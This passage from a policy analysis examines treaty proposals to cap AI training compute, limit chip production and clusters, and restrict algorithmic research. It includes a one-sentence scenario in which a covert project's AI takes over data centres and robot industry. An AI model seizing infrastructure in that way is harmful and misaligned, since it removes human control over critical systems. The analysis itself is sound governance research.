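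Another way to set a cap is to start from today's frontier. Erben and colleagues discuss a threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Based on the estimate for Grok 4, that threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would rise with each new record if crossing it only triggered scrutiny, but a ban would keep it fixed because nobody could legally set a new record. This method requires no theory of danger, but it depends on figures that companies often keep private and could release selectively to influence the threshold.

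The remaining method is to set the cap far below the frontier to allow for what isn't known. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviewed treaty proposals and found that they tend to do this. Tolga Bilge's, for example, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues, by contrast, recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The recommendations differ partly because a regulator with limited staff wants to examine a few models well, while a treaty against superintelligence has to prevent every dangerous model.

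### Why the MIRI draft chose 10^24, 10^23 and 10^22

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, even if those methods improve somewhat. They describe the cap as slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That comparison makes the cap look milder than it is, because DeepSeek-V3 used unusually little compute for such a model. Grok 4 used about 500 times the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Their figure is a cautious judgement, and they expect negotiators to revisit it.

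The draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training is meant to prevent large modifications to older models, 50 to 100 of which had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. If DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and a fifth of that was post-training, that stage used 8 × 10^23, eight times the limit. Smaller interventions, like the 2 per cent that improved the mathematics model, could still fit under it. The draft's notes say that the limit is meant for old models, but its definition of post-training is broad enough to include the later stages of new ones. Read literally, the draft would prohibit the reinforcement learning in the DeepSeek-R1 example.

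Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP because models of that size have so far appeared innocuous and hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep undeclared, would need about a week. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 50 per cent utilisation:

16 × (2 × 9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

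10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The statement is correct. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, the same run would take 18 days. At the faster rate, the cluster would need two years to reach 10^24, so training an illegal new model on undeclared chips would be impractical. But it would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days, so the restriction on cluster size enforces the main cap much better than it enforces the limit on improving old models.

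### Setting the cap too high or too low

A cap that is too low can be raised later. If the cap is too high, developers can legally build a dangerous model, which defeats the treaty's main purpose, and governments may not be able to correct the mistake because copies of the model can spread. Scher and colleagues choose a low cap largely for this reason.

But a low cap would burden developers of small models from the first day. The Commission's annex lists eight small models, among them an image generator with 1 billion parameters and a language model with 600 million. Training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve each one. Under Bilge's proposal, six of the eight would have to move to the international laboratory. Exceptions for medicine and other safe uses would help, but developers would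 still have to apply for them.

A low cap is also harder to police. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 H100s, while one of 10^24 needs about 320. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable before tracking new chips or controlling declared sites does. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 chips. States may therefore be able to enforce the cap that would protect most if everyone complied only against developers who declare their machines.

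### Whether training compute still predicts capability

All of these numbers assume that a model trained with less compute is less capable. In Epoch AI data on 231 language models, reproduced by Erben and colleagues, models trained with more compute do tend to predict text better. Compute is less closely related to useful abilities. It roughly predicts a model's average performance over many tasks, but poorly predicts its performance on any single task. The researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, since small models often outperform larger ones. Reinforcement learning weakens the relationship further. Post-training used a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's compute but improved its reasoning far more than that share would suggest.

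Inference is a more fundamental problem for a training cap, because it can raise a model's performance after training ends. A model can work longer on a problem, or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can typically replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Within limits, a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

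Such gains are expensive because the user pays for the extra computation with every question. A company could hardly serve millions of customers this way, but a government that wanted to solve one important problem might accept the cost. Pistillo and Villalobos want thresholds to account for inference. Erben and colleagues would count it only when it is part of training, as in AlphaGo Zero, because otherwise it depends on what users do later. A developer cannot know before training how long users will run the model on a question.

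Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter, which regulators use to choose which models to examine for danger. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities. This is a good answer to Hooker's objection when the threshold leads to tests and reports, but a much weaker one for a cap, because a prohibited model is never examined. A cap can still work if it bans some harmless large models, but it fails if a small one turns out to be dangerous, and low-compute post-training and long inference both make that more likely.

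Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers could keep improving old models at little cost. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, as companies were still increasing their training compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also concede that once a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference too, with more intrusive monitoring than their draft requires.

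## How algorithmic progress erodes a cap, and lowering the cap to match

Algorithmic progress loosens a cap written in raw FLOP every year without anybody amending it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap C permits this much effective compute after t years:

effective compute = C × r^t

Let F be the size of a larger run that uses the methods available on the day the cap takes effect. Capped training matches that run when C × r^t = F, which gives:

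t = ln(F/C) ÷ ln(r)

The MIRI draft sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4's training run is estimated at 5 × 10^26, or 500 times as much. Developers held to that cap would catch up in 5.7 years if algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year (r = 3), in 2.7 years if r is 10, and in 1.5 years if r is 60. Nobody has measured r well, so it is unclear how long a fixed cap would delay them.

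A low starting cap also gives less protection than it seems to, because the delay grows only logarithmically as the cap is lowered. Setting C ten times lower adds ln(10) ÷ ln(r) years to the delay, which is 2.1 years at r = 3, one year at r = 10 and less than seven months at r = 60.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r directly. A clean test would require training a model at today's scale with the methods of five years ago, and no company has much reason to pay for that. Researchers instead compare the training compute, release dates and scores of existing models.

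The standard historical estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and treated each year's better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more data. The estimate covers only pretraining. Epoch AI reports that, after a later update of the data, its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

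*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It assumes that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods. It estimates k from Meta's Llama models, uses it to calculate b for other models, and converts the rise in b into an algorithmic gain of about sixfold a year. But the estimate of k depends on only 12 models, and two other calculations in the paper gave tenfold and twentyfold.

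*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figure in common use. Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks, listed the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those models. Repeating this for a dozen scores gave rates from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, with a weighted average of about 60-fold and a median of 16-fold.

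The average of 60 is less reliable than the median of 16. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of research. When Scher dropped Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Still, a simple comparison also points to a double-digit rate. Seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher with about a tenth of the compute. For that one pair, the gain is about 40-fold a year.

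Some lower estimates have weaker support than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of roughly three- or fourfold a year. One is the 2024 pretraining estimate expressed as a halving time, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of using models.

The estimates of 3 and 60 differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls, and includes gains from later models learning from earlier ones through distillation and synthetic data. Other researchers try to exclude those gains because they want to measure how fast new methods advance the frontier. Catch-up is the right rate for the formula above because the formula gives the date when capped training matches a run that somebody could already make, and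 under the MIRI draft the old models would still be there to learn from. Once developers try to surpass every existing model, the catch-up rate overstates how fast they will progress, because they no longer have a better model to learn from. It may also overstate the progress of recent models, because developers can tune them to the benchmarks and they reason for longer before they answer.

Ho's best guess, published by Epoch AI in 2026, is that algorithmic progress, including post-training, cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Scher's best guess is twentyfold, with an interval from 2 to 200. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep developers below Grok 4's level for nine years if the rate is twofold a year, but for fourteen months if it is 200-fold.

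### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates come from years in which training runs grew enormously, so they may not hold under a cap, which would stop that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing innovations from small models and measuring the effect. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature explained less than another factor of ten. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

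A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. If r were that low under a cap, developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would need about 15 years to match Grok 4. They would probably need less time than that. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI cap, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the large gains to about 10^23 FLOP, so a developer working at 10^24 would already benefit from them. Developers would lose only whatever extra advantage a method shows above the cap.

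*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the correction with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to do as well. The gain appears to be 3.3-fold. The company then tries its 2026 methods on its 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result. With compute held constant, the gain is 2.5-fold, which lengthens the delay in the formula from 5.2 years to 6.8. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare methods every few months, before their compute has grown much. However, a treaty cap would cut the largest runs 500-fold, so methods designed for giant models might lose more of their value than in this example, which only holds compute constant.

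Better data also accounts for much of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is again well below the estimates for large models, but a developer under a cap could keep improving its data.

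### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not been trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

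Loss figures alone cannot show that algorithmic progress is now seven times faster, because loss falls both when methods improve and when a developer uses more compute. Suppose a new model reaches a loss that would have taken 30 times the previous model's compute with the old methods. Better methods contributed a factor of three if the developer used ten times as much compute as before, and the full factor of 30 if it used the same amount.

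gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the acceleration has a mundane cause. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and enlarged its runs in several steps. The steep line would then reflect delayed progress and should not be extended into 2027.

The flat loss in the years before 2026 can also mislead, by understating progress. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. A chart of loss also misses the algorithmic progress a developer makes by reaching the same loss with less compute. The measurement itself is open to doubt, because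 OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its sample of code is small. Two broader indices of capability show no such break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Cotra and Denain's result makes it risky to assume that r will stay at its historical value of 3, though it doesn't give a value to use instead. It also suggests that progress can come in jumps. A cap lowered steadily once a year could lag well behind that progress.

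### Lowering the cap

Barnett concludes that a training threshold must fall as methods improve. Governments would have to divide the cap by r every year to hold effective compute constant, so a cap of C would fall to C ÷ r^3 after three years. The last column of the table uses the MIRI draft's assumptions about the speed of 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would let anyone keep undeclared.

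| r | Cut over three years | Cap after three years, starting at 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 10^21 | 18 hours |
| 60 | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

The simplest way to lower the cap is to write a fixed schedule into the treaty. Companies could plan for it, and no party could stall a reduction by disputing the evidence. But the drafters would have to guess r in advance. If they cut the cap threefold a year and r turned out to be 10, effective compute would still grow 37-fold in three years. If they cut it tenfold a year and r turned out to be 3, the cap after three years would be 37 times lower than necessary and would outlaw a great deal of harmless work.

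An index would tie the cap to measured efficiency. In one method, based on Davidson's comparison, inspectors would train a model of fixed size each year with the best known techniques and work out how much compute last year's techniques would have needed to match it. But developers would have a reason to keep their best methods out of the test, because every improvement they disclosed would lower their own limit. The parties would also have plenty of room to argue over the size of the cut, since Ho's range for r, from 2 to 50, implies a three-year cut of anywhere from 8-fold to 125,000-fold.

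A limit on pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposes, would adjust automatically to algorithmic progress, because a developer with more efficient methods would reach the permitted loss with less compute and have to stop sooner. But Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning applies in full. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss also varies with how a company splits text into tokens and what data it trains on, so regulators would struggle to apply one limit to several companies.

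Scher and colleagues instead rely on review, and allow the thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect. Reviewers can respond to a sudden jump in algorithmic progress and look at what new models do. But each reduction would outlaw work that had been legal, and under the MIRI draft the US or China could refuse to confirm it. Drafters could combine review with a default schedule of reductions, so that the cap falls unless the parties agree to hold it.

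Governments might not have to lower the cap immediately, because the MIRI draft's cap leaves some margin for better methods. Nobody knows how large that margin is, but if danger began at an effective compute of 10^26, the cap could stay where it was for 4.2 years at r = 3, two years at r = 10 or 1.1 years at r = 60.

### When the cap reaches hardware that nobody can police

Lowering the cap works only while inspectors can find the machines that could break it. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 16 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the original cap. If the cap is divided by r each year, it drops to that level after 1.9 years at r = 3, eleven months at r = 10 and six months at r = 60. From then on, a group could break the cap within three months on chips it never had to declare. Governments could also lower the limit on undeclared clusters, but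 they would then have to find and monitor many more owners.

By the same arithmetic, a single H100 could break the falling cap in a 90-day run after 4.4 years at r = 3, or 2.1 years at r = 10. Governing compute becomes infeasible, in Barnett's example, once somebody can train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card. A treaty could still formally forbid such training, but governments would enforce the ban much as they enforce bans on certain files, with searches and informants.

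### Whether a cap slows algorithmic progress

Defenders of a fixed cap can reply that r depends on the cap, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other methods may need scale to be useful at all. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been wasted effort. A ban on training at 10^26 FLOP would therefore also prevent researchers from learning which methods work at that scale.

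This argument is good for methods meant for giant models but much weaker for those that would erode a cap, because they only have to work at 10^24 FLOP and developers could test them at that scale. The compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 500 such tests, although inspectors might slow them down by having to approve each one. A cap also gives companies more reason to work on efficiency, since it is the main way left to build better models when they can't build bigger ones, and they may move their best researchers onto it.

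Automated researchers would weaken the reply further. Barnett warns that models able to do AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, and the MIRI draft would permit inference on existing models. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

How far this could go under a cap depends on the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort so far doubles efficiency, the returns are 1. Above 1, automated researchers improve themselves faster than ideas become harder to find, and progress accelerates even with fixed hardware. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho notes that they assume r is about 3, and that a true value of 10 would raise them several-fold. But he also notes that they attribute to research some gains that came from larger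 training runs. Ho expects the shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, but gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a year once AI research is automated. Under a 10^24 cap, that would mean an effective compute of 10^29 FLOP, 200 times Grok 4's. Davidson puts less weight on the shortage of compute.

Because the delay is inversely proportional to ln(r), a cap that slowed research enough to lower r from 10 to 3.2 would double the delay from 2.7 years to 5.4. Automated researchers who raised r from 10 to 100 would instead halve the delay from 2.7 years to 16 months. The evidence that a cap would slow research is thin, because nobody has yet observed a frontier laboratory working under one. Barnett does not count on a slowdown, and thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Those restrictions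 would be far less effective once AI systems did the research.

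## Limits on chip production, stockpiles and cluster size

Most proposals limit hardware as well as training runs. They can restrict how many chips factories make, how many a state or company holds, and how big a cluster anyone can run without inspectors. They cover hardware because training runs are far easier to hide than chip plants. A developer who already owns enough chips can start a run without buying or building anything, and from outside, a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody today could secretly build a plant that makes frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

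### Limiting new production

Governments could control AI chip production because so few companies are capable of it. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. Probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processors to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chinese suppliers already produce some notable AI chips, but the country's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is years behind TSMC.

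Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track new AI chips from memory and processor manufacturing through packaging, testing and sale to installation at a declared site. A plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Companies could still sell phone chips, since AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. Member states could normally buy chips from one another, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's unanimous consent. Otherwise a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

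Because tracking chips does not limit their number, the draft lets the Council cap annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one and the Compute Pause Button include production caps. If the world had 20 million AI chips and each lasted five years, a quota of 4 million a year would keep the number steady. But the quota would have to count H100-equivalents rather than chips, because 4 million new chips can do far more computation than the 4 million they replace.

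Without a cap, the stock of AI chips would grow quickly. *Compute Forecast* projects that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could supply 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, at least 350 times the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. As a fallback, Scher and colleagues propose banning all new AI chips if inspectors cannot stop smuggling. A ban would be simpler to check but would prevent every harmless use of the new chips.

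### Limiting what a state or company holds

A state could obey a training cap for years while accumulating chips for inference, then leave the agreement and use them all for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, a million H100s (roughly the number of AI chips that Epoch AI attributes to China) perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. The same run would take nearly five months with 100,000 H100s and four years with 10,000. A limit on holdings gives other states more time to respond, even if every chip is in a declared building.

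The US diffusion framework of January 2025 capped exports of compute to most of the world, but the Trump administration soon rescinded it (CNAS, 2025). It did not limit American holdings, which a treaty would have to do. *Compute Forecast* cites 2026 assumptions that give the US 87 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 11 per cent. An equal ceiling would eliminate most of the US lead, while a ceiling proportional to current holdings would make that lead permanent.

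The MIRI draft starts with an inventory of chips and sets no ceiling on total holdings. Within 120 days, each party would have to submit a register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not keep good chips by writing them off as scrap.

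Commercial records would give inspectors a good start in locating chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But inspectors who know a chip's owner may still not know which building it is in, and some of the remaining chips have no known owner.

### Why 16 H100-equivalents

The draft would next bring the registered clusters under inspection, also within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days. This would let inspectors begin with the easiest sites, but it would give owners of smaller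 clusters longer to hide them.

A cluster crosses the limit if its chips together exceed either the speed of 16 H100s, about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Someone whose chips had twice an H100's memory could therefore keep only eight undeclared. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would cross the limit, as would a single rack of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. Few hobbyists own that much, and Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because smaller clusters would be harder to find. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

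A cluster at the limit needs two years to reach the draft's cap at the faster 8-bit rate, so two clusters could reach it in about a year. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, one cluster would need five years, so reaching the cap in a year would take five clusters. In either case, the hardware is cheap for a state or a company. Repeating Grok 4's run in a year would take about a thousand clusters, even at the 8-bit rate.

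*A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* allow much bigger clusters without a licence but leave a wider margin, because their caps on total compute are a thousand times higher. The table assumes that chips run at their peak 16-bit speed and ignores time lost in communication between clusters.

| Proposal | Largest cluster without a licence or monitoring | Time for one cluster to reach the cap | Clusters needed to reach it in a year |
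|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 16 H100s | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) | 2 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,000 H100s (10^18 FLOP/s) | 32 years (10^27 FLOP) | 32 |
| *A Narrow Path* | About 100 H100s (10^17 FLOP/s) | 317 years (10^27 FLOP) | 317 |

A limit in FLOP/s is easier to check than one on total FLOP, because inspectors can calculate a cluster's peak speed from the number and type of its chips before anybody switches them on, without knowing what they will compute. It also restricts inference, which a training cap does not, but this means it can affect sites that only serve customers. New Carlisle's 700,000 H100-equivalents have a peak speed of about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, seven times the level at which Aguirre would ban a cluster, so the site could not operate as a single machine under that limit.

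### Distributed training

These limits work best if a large training run needs one large cluster. In distributed training, several sites train the same model and exchange updates over a network. If this became efficient enough, a developer could exceed a training cap using clusters each small enough to escape inspection.

The MIRI draft treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so linking small sites to exceed the limit would be illegal. This would be hard to detect because inspectors have no routine access to sites below the limit. The memory limit helps because training takes several times as much memory as the model's parameters alone, which restricts the size of model a small site can train by itself. In case that is not enough, Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or relying on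 intelligence agencies. A lower cluster limit would bring many more owners under inspection, and a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). The essay uses this figure to argue that nobody could secretly train a frontier model on home computers. Training one would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. This is reassuring for a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but much less so for the MIRI draft. If frontier scale means Grok 4's run, 0.1 per cent of it is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the draft's main cap and five times its limit on further training of old models.

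### What would end governments' ability to track chips

Barnett thinks tracking new chips will remain considerably easier than finding those already sold. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may leave no sales records. The danger also depends on how many chips go untracked. If inspectors found 99 per cent of a stock of 20 million, the missing 200,000 could still carry out a very large training run, and finding the same percentage of a bigger stock would leave more missing.

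The prospect of a limit could make chips harder to track, because a government that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile them beforehand and may buy them through channels it hopes inspectors will never examine. Even a state that complies may have good reasons to keep foreigners out of a classified military data centre, but its rivals then cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model. Barnett regards a refusal to admit inspectors as reversible if politics change, whereas the spread of chips to many owners may be permanent.

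A manufacturing method that did not need today's enormous plants would remove the main bottleneck. Barnett considers this speculative, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. A falling training cap could have a similar effect sooner, because older and simpler chips would then be enough to break it, and a secret plant could make those. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect controls on chip production to fail first, because such a plant would still be larger than the clusters that inspectors would have to find at the same cap.

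### Letting compute grow or dismantling the supply chain

Plan A, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, would let the stock of chips keep growing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the US and China would take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones and move an estimated 98.5 per cent of those to sites that both could audit. The two governments would jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. Meanwhile, companies could use the chips for business, and later for AI safety research.

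This growth would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Plan A would therefore make the growth reversible. Each country would either hold kill switches for the other's new data centres or build its own new ones abroad, such as American sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's foreign sites without attacking its homeland. Both arrangements depend on governments agreeing to put some of their most valuable property within a rival's reach, and then acting as planned during a crisis.

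In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger proposes removing the hardware instead. Governments would buy out the companies that make advanced chips and buy back the chips, perhaps well above the market price, under an international agreement with inspections. Krueger argues that consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. In Krueger's view, governments might need to watch former chip engineers but would not need mass surveillance.

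A commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes something similar but would also destroy the EUV machines and the equipment for building them, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge models again would take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart immediately if the agreement collapsed. The commenter also trusts governments to control physical objects far better than the spread of new algorithms.

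One of the scenario's authors replied that this would be a variant of Plan S, the project's option of shutting AI development down, and might be as good as Plan A or better, but objected that it could give covert projects a larger advantage. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is about 0.5 per cent of today's total, so it would give its owner little advantage under Plan A. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same stock could be the largest in the world. By 2040 its owner might have made algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

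The commenter answered that most of the hidden chips would probably fail after about five years, with no factory to replace them. Spies would probably find the project, and governments that had just destroyed their own chip industries would be willing to bomb it. A successful covert project might be more dangerous under Plan A, because its AI could take over the huge data centres and robot industry that the plan would have created. The lack of replacements is a strong objection to a project that needs decades, but 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's run in five months, long before they wore out.

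Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips would give other states much more time, perhaps a decade or more, to stop a country that broke the agreement. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing models, and they trust inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

Another commenter on *AI 2040* favours "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict chip supply but let algorithmic research continue. The commenter thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That estimate depends on a compute shortage substantially slowing algorithmic progress, and there is still little evidence that it would.

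## Restricting research, and what stays permitted

If a shortage of chips does not slow algorithmic progress enough, governments could restrict the research itself. The MIRI draft does this, although Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that a cap alone would eventually force governments to monitor home computers, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong. Progress can also jump without warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. A successful method outside deep learning might need so little compute that no cap would affect it.

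### What the drafts would forbid

The MIRI draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. This covers training methods that significantly improve general-purpose systems or dramatically reduce the compute they need, distributed training that would work outside monitored sites, and methods designed to stay under the FLOP thresholds. It also covers better ways of making AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones, partly because efficient chips draw less power, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

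A Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A company could not get around these rules by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, because all three governments would have to stop the part of the work done in their country.

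*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further, restricting any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and has no general exemption for applications. Its breadth makes it easier to apply, because officials can usually tell whether a method saves compute but must use judgement to decide whether the saving is "dramatic". The MIRI draft would therefore give officials more discretion, though it would do less damage to ordinary science.

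### Checking that nobody does the research

Under the MIRI draft, each government would set up an agency to tell researchers what is restricted, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, though the person's home country could supervise the interviews. The officials could also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

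Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. They counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models, then raised the figure to about 5,000 to cover other companies. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would take about 20 interviews per working day. The group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed.

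The MIRI draft also relies on whistleblowers. It protects those who report violations in good faith, cancels any contract that would silence them, and requires governments to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues mention paying informants, but warn that states may see this as paying citizens to betray their own country. An unfamiliar technique in a declared training run also suggests that somebody has been doing forbidden research.

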